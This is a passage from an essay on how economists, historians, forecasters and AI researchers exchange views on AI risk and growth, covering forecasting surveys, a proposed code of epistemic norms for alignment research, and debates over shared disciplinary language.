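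So agreed wording improved understanding somewhat. It gave the two sides a precise measure of their disagreement, and a second agreed wording showed that the first had hidden something. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run both exercises, defends the numbers similarly in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says disagreement in policy debates is much harder to discuss without a set of probabilities to refer to.

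By the four tests, these exercises kept the parties distinct, perhaps too much so. The parties exchanged little except information about each other's beliefs. The adversarial collaboration did better than the tournament on the test of who sets the questions, because participants helped choose the events to watch for. But both sides already reasoned in the rationalists' syntax of probabilities, so a historian who thinks nobody can assign probabilities to events in 2100 had no way to take part as a sceptic.

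### The same questions for economists and AI researchers

The survey by Karger and colleagues offers the best chance to see the effect of shared wording, because economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public all answered the same questions and explained their answers in writing. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

The written explanations are fairly good evidence that respondents understood the scenarios in much the same way, though not quite as the survey described them. Those who departed from the scenario of rapid progress usually imagined AI improving faster at mental work, and more slowly at physical work, than the text said.

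But asking for numbers caused problems. Even after Karger and colleagues checked the answers for contradictions and invited people to revise them, between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists' answers on any one question fitted no consistent set of probabilities. The team left these answers out of its analysis of disagreement. The curves that the team fitted may have caused part of the problem. The people willing to work this way were also unusual, as only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists whom the team invited finished.

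The public and the economists also disagreed about policy where their forecasts were similar. The public's forecasts of growth without any assumption about AI were close to the economists', yet 57 per cent of the public wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, against 14 per cent of the economists. A politician who saw only these forecasts would learn very little about what either group wanted.

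One result supports letting other disciplines write some of the questions. If AI advanced rapidly, the AI specialists expected faster growth in 2050 than the economists did. But they expected a lower income for the typical household, $95,000 compared with the economists' $100,000, because they thought workers would get a smaller share of output. A forecaster interested in takeoff would have asked only about growth and concluded that the AI specialists were more optimistic. The difference in expected income emerged because economists routinely ask who gets the gains.

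### Definitions, norms and other people's questions

Agreed definitions are the easiest remedy. If "catastrophe" is defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, an outsider can take part without spending years on a forum to learn what the word means. An outsider can also decline more easily, because a scholar can dispute one sentence instead of a whole way of talking. But the tournament defined its terms exactly, and its two groups still differed about eightfold on extinction. A definition also gives power to whoever writes it, as Cunningham's definition of AGI did when it ruled out bottlenecks in advance.

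Norms of evidence could do more for outsiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University published in July 2026, sets out a code of conduct with eight principles and a scoring system for journals, funders and laboratories. Navaie argues that researchers who say a system is safe must show what it will not do, and must plan for the worst case instead of the average one. Aviation and nuclear regulators already reason this way. The code would make the record behind a claim open to challenge, but it would not certify that any system is safe.

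Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine discussed the limits of their results, four reported worst-case or adversarial performance, and one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent check of its main claim, but with so small a sample, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie scored the papers alone. A larger study with a second scorer is under way.

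The code would mainly help outsiders see how the stronger side reaches its conclusions. An economist or a security scholar who could read the record behind a claim such as "this model is aligned" would depend less on the company's word, and an exchange with enforced features would become more open. A safety engineer might find it even easier to contribute, because the standards would be familiar. But there is no evidence yet that the code works. In a trial on eight papers, scorers agreed well (0.79 out of a possible 1), which shows only that people can apply it consistently. Navaie acknowledges that nobody wants to go first, because a laboratory that adopts the code alone takes on burdens its rivals avoid. Journals and funders could solve that problem by requiring everyone to adopt the code, though funders have little hold over the largest companies.

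The most direct way to change who sets the questions is to let each discipline write its own. Nobody seems to have tried this systematically. Karger's survey, in which economists shaped the scenarios, comes closest, and its question about household income suggests that the idea has promise. In a fuller version, historians, economists, security scholars and machine-learning researchers would each write ten questions, and everyone would answer all forty. Historians might ask how many years will pass between the first large loss of jobs to AI and the recovery of ordinary wages. Security scholars might ask whether inspectors from one country will have visited another's data centres by 2035.

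Some of these questions would be hard to settle, and forecasters would object, with some reason, that a vague question makes it impossible to tell who was right. The organisers could help with the wording but let the discipline that proposed each question decide its subject. They could also allow the answer "this question rests on a mistake", with reasons. Forecasting surveys seldom record that answer, though it may be the one scholars from other fields most often want to give.

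### Would more shared language flatten the disciplines?

Some of these remedies would spread the vocabulary that critics worry about. If economists and historians all learn to talk fluently with AI researchers, they may come to think like them, and the exchange would look equal only because nobody disagreed anymore.

Plaisance and Kennedy raise a version of this objection against the imitation game. They argue that the game rewards outsiders for sounding like insiders, although outsiders are useful mainly because they know or assume something different. Their example is the activists who learned enough medicine during the AIDS epidemic to argue with researchers about drug trials. Researchers assumed doctors should not prescribe a drug until trials had shown it to be safe. The activists replied that patients with a fatal illness and no other treatment might reasonably take the risk, and the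 rules for trials changed. Plaisance and Kennedy think these activists would probably have failed an imitation game, because their criticisms and way of speaking would have given them away. They prefer to ask whether a person can "interact interestingly" with the experts.

Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game, and that most people with useful knowledge of a field could not. They worry that a looser standard would let people claim expertise just by using the term. The two standards suit different purposes. A committee deciding whom to hear on AI should use the looser one, or it will hear only from people who agree with each other. If the same committee wants to know whether a historian's account of scaling laws is correct, it needs a standard closer to Collins and Evans's.

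The activists are also the best answer to the fear of flattening, because learning the researchers' language made their disagreement more effective. Scholars lose their own discipline when they stop practising it, not when they learn to talk about another. The danger is still real, and Gorman and colleagues describe the risk that an embedded scholar will become unable "to take off the metaphorical lab coat". Even the stronger side may have reason to care, since Collins and Evans think a specialist language decays unless its speakers keep in touch with people who do the work. If labour economists stopped measuring wages in order to write about takeoff, forecasters who borrow their ideas would soon have no practising labour economists to learn from.

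It therefore seems safer to have a few people who speak both languages, like Kemman's brokers, than to teach everyone a common one. Surveys can likewise ask everyone to forecast the same quantities but let them give reasons in their own terms. Karger's economists, for example, explained their modest forecasts by pointing to ageing populations, the time it takes to build power stations and the decades electricity took to raise productivity. If economists in a later survey began to give the forecasters' reasons instead, that would be an early sign of flattening, even if their numbers had not changed.
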